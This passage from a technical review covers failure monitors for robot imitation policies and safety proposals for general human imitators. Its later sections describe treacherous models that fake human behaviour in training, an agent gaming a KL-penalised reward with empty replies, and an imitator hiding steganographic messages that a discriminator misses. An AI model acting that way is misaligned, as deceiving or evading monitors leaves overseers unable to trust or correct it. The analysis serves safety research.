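The researchers chose each method's window and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. Neither kind of input is clearly better. logpZO scored best on sorting and PCA-kmeans scored best on stacking, but PCA-kmeans flagged every successful run on the chair task.

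FIPER raises an alarm only if the RND score and the entropy score both exceed their thresholds. Its balanced accuracy was 78 percent, four points higher than with entropy alone. But nearly all of the gain came from the two real-robot tasks, which had only 20 test runs each. On the chair task, accuracy rose from 80 to 96 percent. On the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test runs in total, adding the RND observation check improved accuracy by no more than about one point.

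The researchers also tried raising an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold.

| Threshold | Both alarms required: failures caught | Both: successes passed | Either alarm enough: failures caught | Either: successes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 100% | 5% |
| Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 98% | 18% |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 87% | 93% | 43% |

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and fails in 50. With time-varying thresholds, requiring both alarms would catch about 45 of the failures but also stop about 330 of the 950 successful runs. Accepting either alarm would catch all 50 failures but stop about 900 of the successful runs.

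Using the same thresholds for both rules puts the either-alarm rule at a slight disadvantage, because it needs stricter ones. With constant thresholds, the either-alarm rule caught 93 percent of failures but passed only 43 percent of successful runs. The both-alarms rule with time-varying thresholds caught 91 percent of failures and passed 65 percent of successful runs. On these tasks, then, requiring both alarms was the better way to catch about nine failures in ten.

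If the conformal guarantee limits each check's false-alarm rate to 5 percent, requiring both checks to raise an alarm keeps the combined rate at or below 5 percent, while accepting an alarm from either can raise it to 10 percent. But requiring both can never catch more failures than the weaker check catches alone. If two independent checks each caught 90 percent of failures, requiring both would catch 81 percent and accepting either would catch 99 percent. FIPER missed few additional failures by requiring both scores, because most failures triggered both.

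### Confident mistakes

FIPER's rule cannot catch a robot that is confidently wrong. In the sorting task, the arm should push each block into the box of the same colour. Suppose a badly trained policy pushes the red block towards the blue box, and all 32 sampled plans agree. The entropy is zero, and successive plans match, so STAC would miss the error too. The table looks normal as the block moves, so the input is not unfamiliar either. Few demonstrators would push the block there, but an uncertainty score does not measure how likely a person is to take an action, which is also why it would miss the imitator that drove confidently at the mattress.

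The observation check may react once the red block is in the wrong box, but FIPER would still raise no alarm because the entropy remains low. An arm that moved confidently towards an unfamiliar obstacle could also trigger the observation check at once, and low entropy would again prevent an alarm. Because FIPER requires both alarms, it misses every failure in which the policy is wrong without being uncertain. Such cases were probably uncommon in its tests, since it caught 91 percent of failures with its most sensitive thresholds. They may be more common in a policy that has learned a false shortcut from a lot of consistent data.

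Measuring a policy's distance from human actions is difficult in practice. Diffusion and flow-matching policies can generate plans, but they don't readily give the probability of a particular plan. A chunk of 16 actions for an arm with seven joints contains 112 numbers, and two people doing the same task would almost never produce the same ones. A separate human model would have to learn which differences are ordinary variation. Measuring the policy's uncertainty avoids this problem because it compares the policy only with itself.

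FIPER also bases its standard of normal behaviour on the robot. It trains its RND network and sets its thresholds on the policy's own successful runs, so a habit that no demonstrator had would count as normal if the robot usually succeeded with it. This is reasonable for predicting task failure, but such a monitor cannot detect whether the robot still acts like its demonstrators.

Agia and colleagues designed their monitor, Sentinel, to account for confident failures. They divide failures into erratic ones, in which the robot's plans keep changing, and task-progression failures, in which the robot acts consistently but gets nowhere or carries out the wrong plan. It might stall, drift away or place an object in the wrong spot. STAC checks for erratic behaviour. In parallel, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video, checks whether the robot is making progress.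 It is given a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. Sentinel stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm.

In tests with changes that mainly caused task-progression failures, STAC caught only 44 percent of them. Sentinel caught 93 percent, for a 7 percent increase in the false-alarm rate. On a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs, the results were:

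| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes passed |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 80% | 90% |
| Vision-language model | 90% | 100% |
| Sentinel | 100% | 90% |

Accepting an alarm from either monitor makes sense when both raise few false alarms and they catch different failures, which is why it worked for Sentinel. It did not work for FIPER. Requiring both alarms makes more sense there, because FIPER's two scores each flagged about half of the successful runs and overlapped heavily on failures.

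Combining STAC with observation checks would have worked poorly in one of these tests, in which two robots had to close a box of unfamiliar size. The robots succeeded in 41 percent of the runs, but all three checks based on similarity to familiar observations flagged every success. STAC caught 99 percent of the failures and passed 93 percent of the successes.

The vision-language model needs a sequence of images to track movement. GPT-4o, the 2024 model in this test, classified every run as a failure when given a single image. Its answers took 14 seconds on average, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect a stalled robot. Newer models would probably do better.

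### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that build on vision-language models and take a written instruction as well as camera images. One policy can therefore perform many tasks, and the right action in a scene depends on the instruction. If two cups are on the table, reaching for the left one is wrong when the instruction was to pick up the right one. A human model for such a robot therefore has to include the instruction in the situation s.

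*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) again combines a check on each side and raises an alarm if either check does. The observation check measures how far the numbers just before the policy's final layer are from their average over the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary widely. These numbers also depend on the random noise from which the policy starts, so the check always uses the same noise to ensure that only the observation can change the score.

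The action check compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, as STAC does, but needs only one plan at each step. It divides the difference by how far the gripper is due to move, because a one-centimetre disagreement matters more during a slow, precise movement than during a fast one. It also averages over time, since a robot may change its plan once for a good reason. Together, the two checks increased computing time by at most about 2 percent.

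Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs on six real tasks and many simulated ones. The action check worked well when the robot became jerky. The observation check tended to do better when the robot kept repeating a failed attempt or fell back on a default movement that did not suit the scene. The researchers summarised precision and recall over all thresholds in a score with a maximum of 1. With one VLA on a drawer task, the action check scored 0.83, the observation check 0.90 and the combination 0.91. With the other VLA on a kitchen task, however, the action check scored 0.99, and combining it with the weaker observation check, which scored 0.62, lowered the result to 0.74. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

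Tasks that were absent when developers built a monitor are a harder test of whether it works. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier scores with classifiers that learn from labelled failures. The table gives balanced accuracy for two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, on simulated household tasks.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, known tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, known tasks | π0, new tasks |
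|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67% | 51% | 79% | 63% |
| logpZO | 66% | 55% | 79% | 68% |
| STAC | 67% | 62% | 62% | 49% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 61% | 60% | 67% | 61% |
| Hide-and-Seek classifier | 85% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The observation scores were much less accurate on new tasks, as one would expect if a new task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot is doing it well. Entropy's accuracy fell less but was never very high. On another set of tasks with a third VLA, however, logpZO was somewhat more accurate on new tasks than on known ones.

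The Hide-and-Seek classifier reads the VLA's internal representation of its actions. Each training run is labelled a success or a failure, but the label doesn't show when the failure began. Labelling every moment of a failed run as bad would teach the classifier that a good grasp was a mistake because the robot dropped the object later. So Park and colleagues train it to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. They also find the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and train the classifier to make the average score after that point higher than the average before it.

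A classifier trained on labelled failures can learn what a confident mistake looks like if the training runs contain such mistakes. The good results on new tasks suggest that failures on different tasks share features. But the new tasks came from the same benchmarks as the known ones, and the classifier learns to separate success from failure rather than human actions from unhuman ones.

Comparing actions with demonstrations is rarer. Tang and Zhi's *AutoIntervene* looks up what demonstrators did at similar moments. *SentryVLA* (2026) instead trains a model to predict how far each of the VLA's proposed chunks is from an expert's reference action. The model learns from chunks sampled from the VLA in situations where the expert's action is known, and a conformal correction on separate data then adjusts its predictions. Like SafeDAgger's safety policy, the finished model estimates deviation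 without asking the expert.

At each planning step, a separate check first measures the Mahalanobis distance of the robot's situation from normal ones and pauses the robot if the distance is too great. Otherwise the VLA generates several chunks, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted deviation. This order makes sense because the predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. But the action check only ranks the chunks and cannot stop the robot. If the predicted deviations were 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 on a scale where expert-like actions score below 0.10, the robot would still carry out the first chunk. An engineer could fix this by adding a threshold on the lowest predicted deviation, so that the robot also pauses when every chunk is far from what the expert would do.

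## Proposals for general imitators of people

Driving networks and robot arms each imitate people at one kind of task. Some AI safety researchers have considered a general imitator, which would learn from all kinds of human behaviour and then write messages, run software or manage projects as a person would. The researcher Paul Christiano calls such a system a copycat in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He writes that a copycat is appealing because it would never do anything its user wouldn't do, so it would not scheme to take over the world unless the user would. The evidence about these proposals is mostly arguments and mathematical proofs, with very few experiments.

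### Telling a catastrophe from human behaviour

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept extinction. A system that did both would be easy to tell from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so such behaviour should become less likely as the learner improves. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter see danger in agents that plan far ahead to maximise a reward, because training makes these agents competent rather than human-like.

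The argument relies on an output check built into training, since the penalty −log π(a|s) rises when the imitator gives human actions a low probability. The argument also covers only extinction. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. If so, an output check would pass a harmful action because a person would take it too.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, objects that the imitator may learn the wrong process behind human choices. People plan, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn to imitate them by planning too, but probably not exactly as they do. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Power and resources could be useful to such a planner for almost any goal. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem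 is, and notes that small errors in the copy may be harmless.

The dispute depends on where the two kinds of planner would act differently. If a correct model typically gives people's recorded choices a probability of 0.95 and the unlimited planner gives them 0.90, their penalties differ by about 541 over 10,000 decisions, and training will strongly favour the correct model. If the planners make the same choice in every recorded situation, their penalties are equal, however many records are used. Krueger's objection is therefore strongest for mistakes that appear only in new situations, where an operator would need an input check.

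Cohen and Hutter reply that the differences should show up in the records, because no human behaviour is optimal in the sense the objection needs. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper does not first take over the world to make sure it is right. They also think it would be needlessly complicated for a model to treat most actions as human and those in a few contexts as optimal. This is a good answer to the worry about a planner that always ignores human limits, but it is less convincing about one that departs from human behaviour only when it has an opportunity no demonstrator had.

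Cohen and Hutter adapt an argument from Evan Hubinger and colleagues that threatens output checks more directly. A system with its own goals might recognise that it is in training, imitate people so that training leaves those goals alone, and pursue them once deployed. Every recorded action would then look human. Cohen and Hutter reply that training does not encourage any part of the network to model a world that lasts beyond the next parameter update. They add that, during training, the scheming part would be useful only for approving the output of the part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would work as well, so training should gradually put the scheming part's capacity to better use. They concede that this second reply depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

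They also consider an imitator that writes a story about an AI taking over the world. The human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story should not contain a plan that would work.

### Asking when the leading models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that can ask the demonstrator to take over at any time. They wanted guarantees for an imitator that gets only one attempt. Earlier theory mostly assumed repeated runs, in which a driving program, for example, could start again after a crash.

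The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a weight for each, representing how plausible it is. It then repeats these steps:

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Take the action with that probability.
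3. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act instead.
4. If the demonstrator acted, update the weights by Bayes' theorem. The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence.

With α = 0.1 and weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, the imitator keeps only the first two models. The third falls just short because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the sum of the first three weights. In the invented example below, two kept models give the probabilities that a driver will pass a mattress in the road on the left, pass it on the right or drive straight on.

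| Case | First model | Second model | Imitator acts alone | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0 |
| Some disagreement | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0 | 0.20 |
| Complete disagreement | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

These models predict probabilities, whereas each network in Menda and colleagues' ensemble proposes a single action. In the first case, the imitator can therefore predict with confidence that drivers vary, so it does not need to ask.

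The method combines both checks. Asking checks the input, because models that all fit the records tend to disagree where the records leave unclear what a person would do. Taking the lowest probability limits the output. If the kept models include the true demonstrator, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action by itself.

Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the true model's initial weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the expected value of Σθₜ³ is at most

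S = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, the imitator's questions must become rare, but they need not stop. For example, asking with probability 1/√t at step t gives a sum of about 2.6 but leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The probability that the true model is always kept is at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator safer but weakens the limit on how often it asks.

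Their main safety theorem concerns any event that would have probability p over t steps if the demonstrator always acted. It assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever took it. With X = t²S and y = (X/p)^(1/3)/3, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays among the kept ones is at most

X / (27 [log(y / log(1 + y))]³).

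An event that the demonstrator would never cause has a bound of zero. But for rare events, the bound falls very slowly as p, the event's probability under the demonstrator, decreases. Even if X were only 1,000, far smaller than in any realistic use, an event with a p of one in a billion would have a bound of 17 percent. Reducing p to one in a billion billion would lower the bound only to 2 percent.

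The researchers' own small test went much better than the bounds guarantee. The imitator had to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency as the demonstrator would, using 531,441 possible models of her. A client would leave if the choices fitted the wrong set of preferences more than 100 times better than the right one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, about 12,300 of them with a request, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the models began with equal weights, S would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to limit anything in a run of that length.

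All of this assumes that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person in some way. If every kept model made the same mistake, the imitator would make it too, without asking the demonstrator.

### How many questions treacherous models could cause

Some of the models could predict a person correctly until a well-chosen moment and then propose something catastrophic. Cohen and Christiano debated how many questions it would take to eliminate such treacherous models in the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Starting from a million models, about 20 questions are enough if each one rules out half of the models that remain. But if each model errs at a different moment, a question may rule out only one model, and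 the imitator may need nearly a million questions.

Cohen thought the second case far-fetched, because a typical observation contradicts a large share of the models. Christiano replied that competent treacherous models would almost never make errors, so ordinary observations would not remove them. He also questioned whether the correct model would start with a reasonable weight. He would not be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, the correct one took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one. In a scheme that halves a model's weight for each additional bit, the correct model would then start with about 10³⁰ times less weight than the treacherous one.

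Cohen expected the correct model to be shorter than a treacherous one, since a treacherous model has to predict what the person would do and also determine when to act differently. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one it contains, because it can generate the longer program and then run it.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a voting rule for a simple case with two actions and models that make definite predictions. If the treacherous models have a combined weight of at most ε, the imitator can safely act when one action leads the other by more than ε, because that action would still lead without them. When the lead is smaller, it asks. Christiano agreed that this settled how many questions are needed if people are also predictable. But the number depends on the ratio of ε to the correct model's weight, and he thought there was a significant chance that this ratio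 was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also doubted that asking is always safe, because many systems might stop and wait at the same moment.

### A penalty for departing from the human model

Developers often want a system to do better than the people it learned from. A common method starts with an imitator, trains it further to earn a reward, and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, state that all the leading language models of the time were trained like this. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy π and the human model β:

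KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / β(a|s)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions. It equals the average action deviation of the agent's choices, as scored by the human model, minus the agent's own entropy. It is therefore an output check that operates during training.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the policy that such training aims for. Each of the human model's probabilities is multiplied by e raised to the power of the reward divided by the penalty's strength, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the human model gives a strange action a probability of 0.001, and the action's reward, divided by the penalty's strength, is 7 higher than that of the alternatives. Since e⁷ is about 1,097, the policy takes the action about 52 percent of the time. If the human model gave the action a probability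 of exactly zero, no reward could raise it.

A learned human model rarely assigns an action a probability of exactly zero, and this makes the penalty unreliable. Suppose people never take an action but the model gives it a probability of 0.005. The model is still very good by the usual standard, because the divergence of people from the model, KL(people‖model), is only 0.005. An agent that copies the model exactly receives no penalty, yet KL(agent‖people) is infinite because the agent sometimes takes the action that people never take.

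Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show why this gets worse in unprecedented situations. They consider an idealised human model that averages over every computer program that could predict the demonstrators, giving shorter programs more weight. Any program that has predicted people well so far can be modified to behave the same way until some event E happens, and then choose whatever earns the most reward. If E has never happened, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so the records fit both equally well.

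The altered program's weight is lower only because the program is longer. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the weight falls by a factor of at most 2^Δ. The human model therefore assigns the reward-seeking behaviour a share of at least 2^−Δ after E, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way. An agent that switches to this behaviour incurs a total penalty of at most Δ bits. Further actions of the same kind add almost nothing to the penalty, because each one makes the altered program seem more likely to be the correct one.

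An instruction of 1,000 bits would incur a penalty of about 693 nats (natural-logarithm units). If developers allowed an average penalty of 0.01 nats per decision, an agent could accumulate 10,000 nats over a million decisions. The instruction can also be fairly short, because "maximise the reward" is a simple rule and many unprecedented events are easy to describe.

More demonstrations help very little. Events that appear in them are no longer unprecedented, so the next unprecedented event takes slightly longer to describe, but the researchers proved that the description's length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars keep encountering strange road conditions despite enormous datasets.

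The output check fails here because the input is new. With hospital orders, sparse records made ordinary treatment look anomalous, but here they make unhuman actions look possible, because a model with appropriate uncertainty about what a person would do must assign some probability to almost any action. An input check for E could at least warn the operator that the human model's probabilities had become guesses.

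The theorem proves that a dangerous policy with a small KL penalty exists, but it doesn't prove that a real agent would find it. It also assumes that near-maximal reward is harmful, and the ideal human model requires more computation than any machine can perform. Still, the KL penalty is better than some alternatives. If developers instead limited the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes, the agent would raise the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even if the human model were perfect.

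### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether real models behave like this, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation. The human model was Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, and another copy of it played the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward depended on that score. The researchers gave each agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, which could last up to 256 tokens.

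The agents with the larger budget learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty replies, which established a pattern, so Mixtral then assigned a fairly high probability to further empty replies. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Agents with the smaller budget sent empty replies less consistently and did not have enough budget to change the spacing.

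A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always follow a pattern that the human model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 recorded conversations. If they are right, the agent behaved less like people than its penalty indicated. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies was at least as high, even though the average penalty per token was lower. Developers who limit only the average could therefore miss the change in behavior.

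When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over those of the larger-budget agents 89 percent of the time, and over those of the smaller-budget agents 85 percent. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple, unhuman behaviour on a small budget. It did not test an unprecedented event from outside, because the conversation started normally and the agent's own silence made it strange, as in the drift towards the kerb.

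### Leaving probability unassigned in new situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help, instead of from an ordinary human model. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. If the true demonstrator is one of those models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so the penalty is at least as large as it would be with a perfect model of the demonstrator. The imitator then also gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take, so the agent can't take it either.

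In some new situations the cautious model may assign every action zero probability, so the agent must stop and ask. The researchers expect the restriction to limit how far an agent can surpass people. They also do not know how to compute a good approximation. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because it may leave out an important possibility.

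*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) penalises novelty instead of using a human model. The agent maximises reward and can hand control to trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long period of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything unfamiliar and a lot to lose. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

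With L = 100, for example, an agent that otherwise expects a reward of 1 hands control to a mentor once it estimates about a 2 percent chance of the worst outcome. A moment's novelty depends on the length of the shortest program that could pick it out from the history so far. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent, acting by itself, does not cause a sufficiently simple kind of event until a mentor has caused one. The method is mainly an input check, and its safety depends on the mentors.

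Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. These periods become rarer, but only slowly under the schedule in the proof. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, mentors would still be in control about 70 percent of the time at step one million, and 26 percent at step one billion.

### Imitators that cannot do what people do

The copycat and cautious imitator proposals both assume that the system can act as people do. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds, but whose pile collapses 5 percent of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. Under several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best if it knocks the blocks over every time.

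An output check would give the same result. A collapse has an action deviation of 3.0 because people cause a collapse in one of every 20 trials. A slow success has an infinite deviation because people never produce one, so the check would flag it even though it is the only useful thing the robot can do.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a remedy in which the imitator and the person each adapt to the other. The imitator learns to fool a discriminator, as in GAIL, while the person looks for ways of doing the task that resemble the imitator's, such as stacking the blocks slowly. The method requires a task that both can do in ways the discriminator can't tell apart.

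*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example from a video game. If only the human player can collect stars, the discriminator may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An imitator trained to pass as human could then spend its time trying to collect stars and score badly, even if it could have scored well another way. The player should therefore stop collecting stars, and the discriminator should train again. It also needs to train against the imitator's earlier strategies, or the two may keep cycling through the same strategies.

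The discriminator could later serve as a monitor. A person is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so a discriminator that can recognise catastrophic consequences can treat them as a sign that the imitator chose the action. Christiano suggests rejecting any action that the discriminator attributes to the imitator. The discriminator must then predict the consequences before the action takes place, which is harder than recognising a catastrophe afterwards.

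### Hidden messages and retrodiction

A discriminator can also miss differences that matter. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes an imitator that produces photographs of cat drawings, as people do, but hides messages in them (steganography). A photograph with a million pixels could carry 10,000 binary digits, enough for about 1,250 letters, if the imitator changed the brightness of 10,000 pixels by at most one level in 256. Ordinary camera noise can cause changes of that size.

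The imitator can place the message anywhere and encode it in any way, so a much less capable discriminator would probably not find it. The discriminator's score would stay near 1/2, as it would for a perfect imitator. Christiano notes that experiments with generative adversarial networks also show that the two sides need to be roughly equal in ability. Giving the discriminator access to the imitator's internal workings would help it find messages, but in training it would also reveal which photographs came from the machine, since a person has no such workings. A monitor of the finished imitator would not have that problem, because the operator already knows the source.

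Arbital compares this method with retrodiction, which requires the imitator to have given a high probability to the answer a person gave. The imitator's score is the logarithm of that probability, as in behavioural cloning. Retrodiction doesn't need a discriminator to find the message, because any probability the imitator gives to photographs with messages leaves less for the photographs people take.

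The page lists avoiding steganography as an advantage of retrodiction, but retrodiction protects only weakly against rare hidden messages. If half of the imitator's photographs contained a hidden message, the probability of each human photograph would fall by half, raising the log loss by 0.69 per photograph. If one photograph in a million did, the loss would rise by 0.000001, which could easily have no effect on training.

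Retrodiction has two other disadvantages. First, a system may be able to imitate people efficiently without having an efficient way to calculate how probable their answers were. Language models avoid part of this difficulty because they give a probability to each token in turn. Second, the penalty does not show whether the imitator is performing badly in absolute terms. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive, a discriminator can detect an imitator that can't by checking its solutions. Under retrodiction, an imitator that guessed each of 50 empty squares at random would have a penalty of 110, whereas one that could solve the puzzle would have a penalty near zero. But a good model's penalty on a human essay might be 500 because people write unpredictably, so an engineer who saw only the penalties of 110 and 500 would not know which imitator needed fixing.
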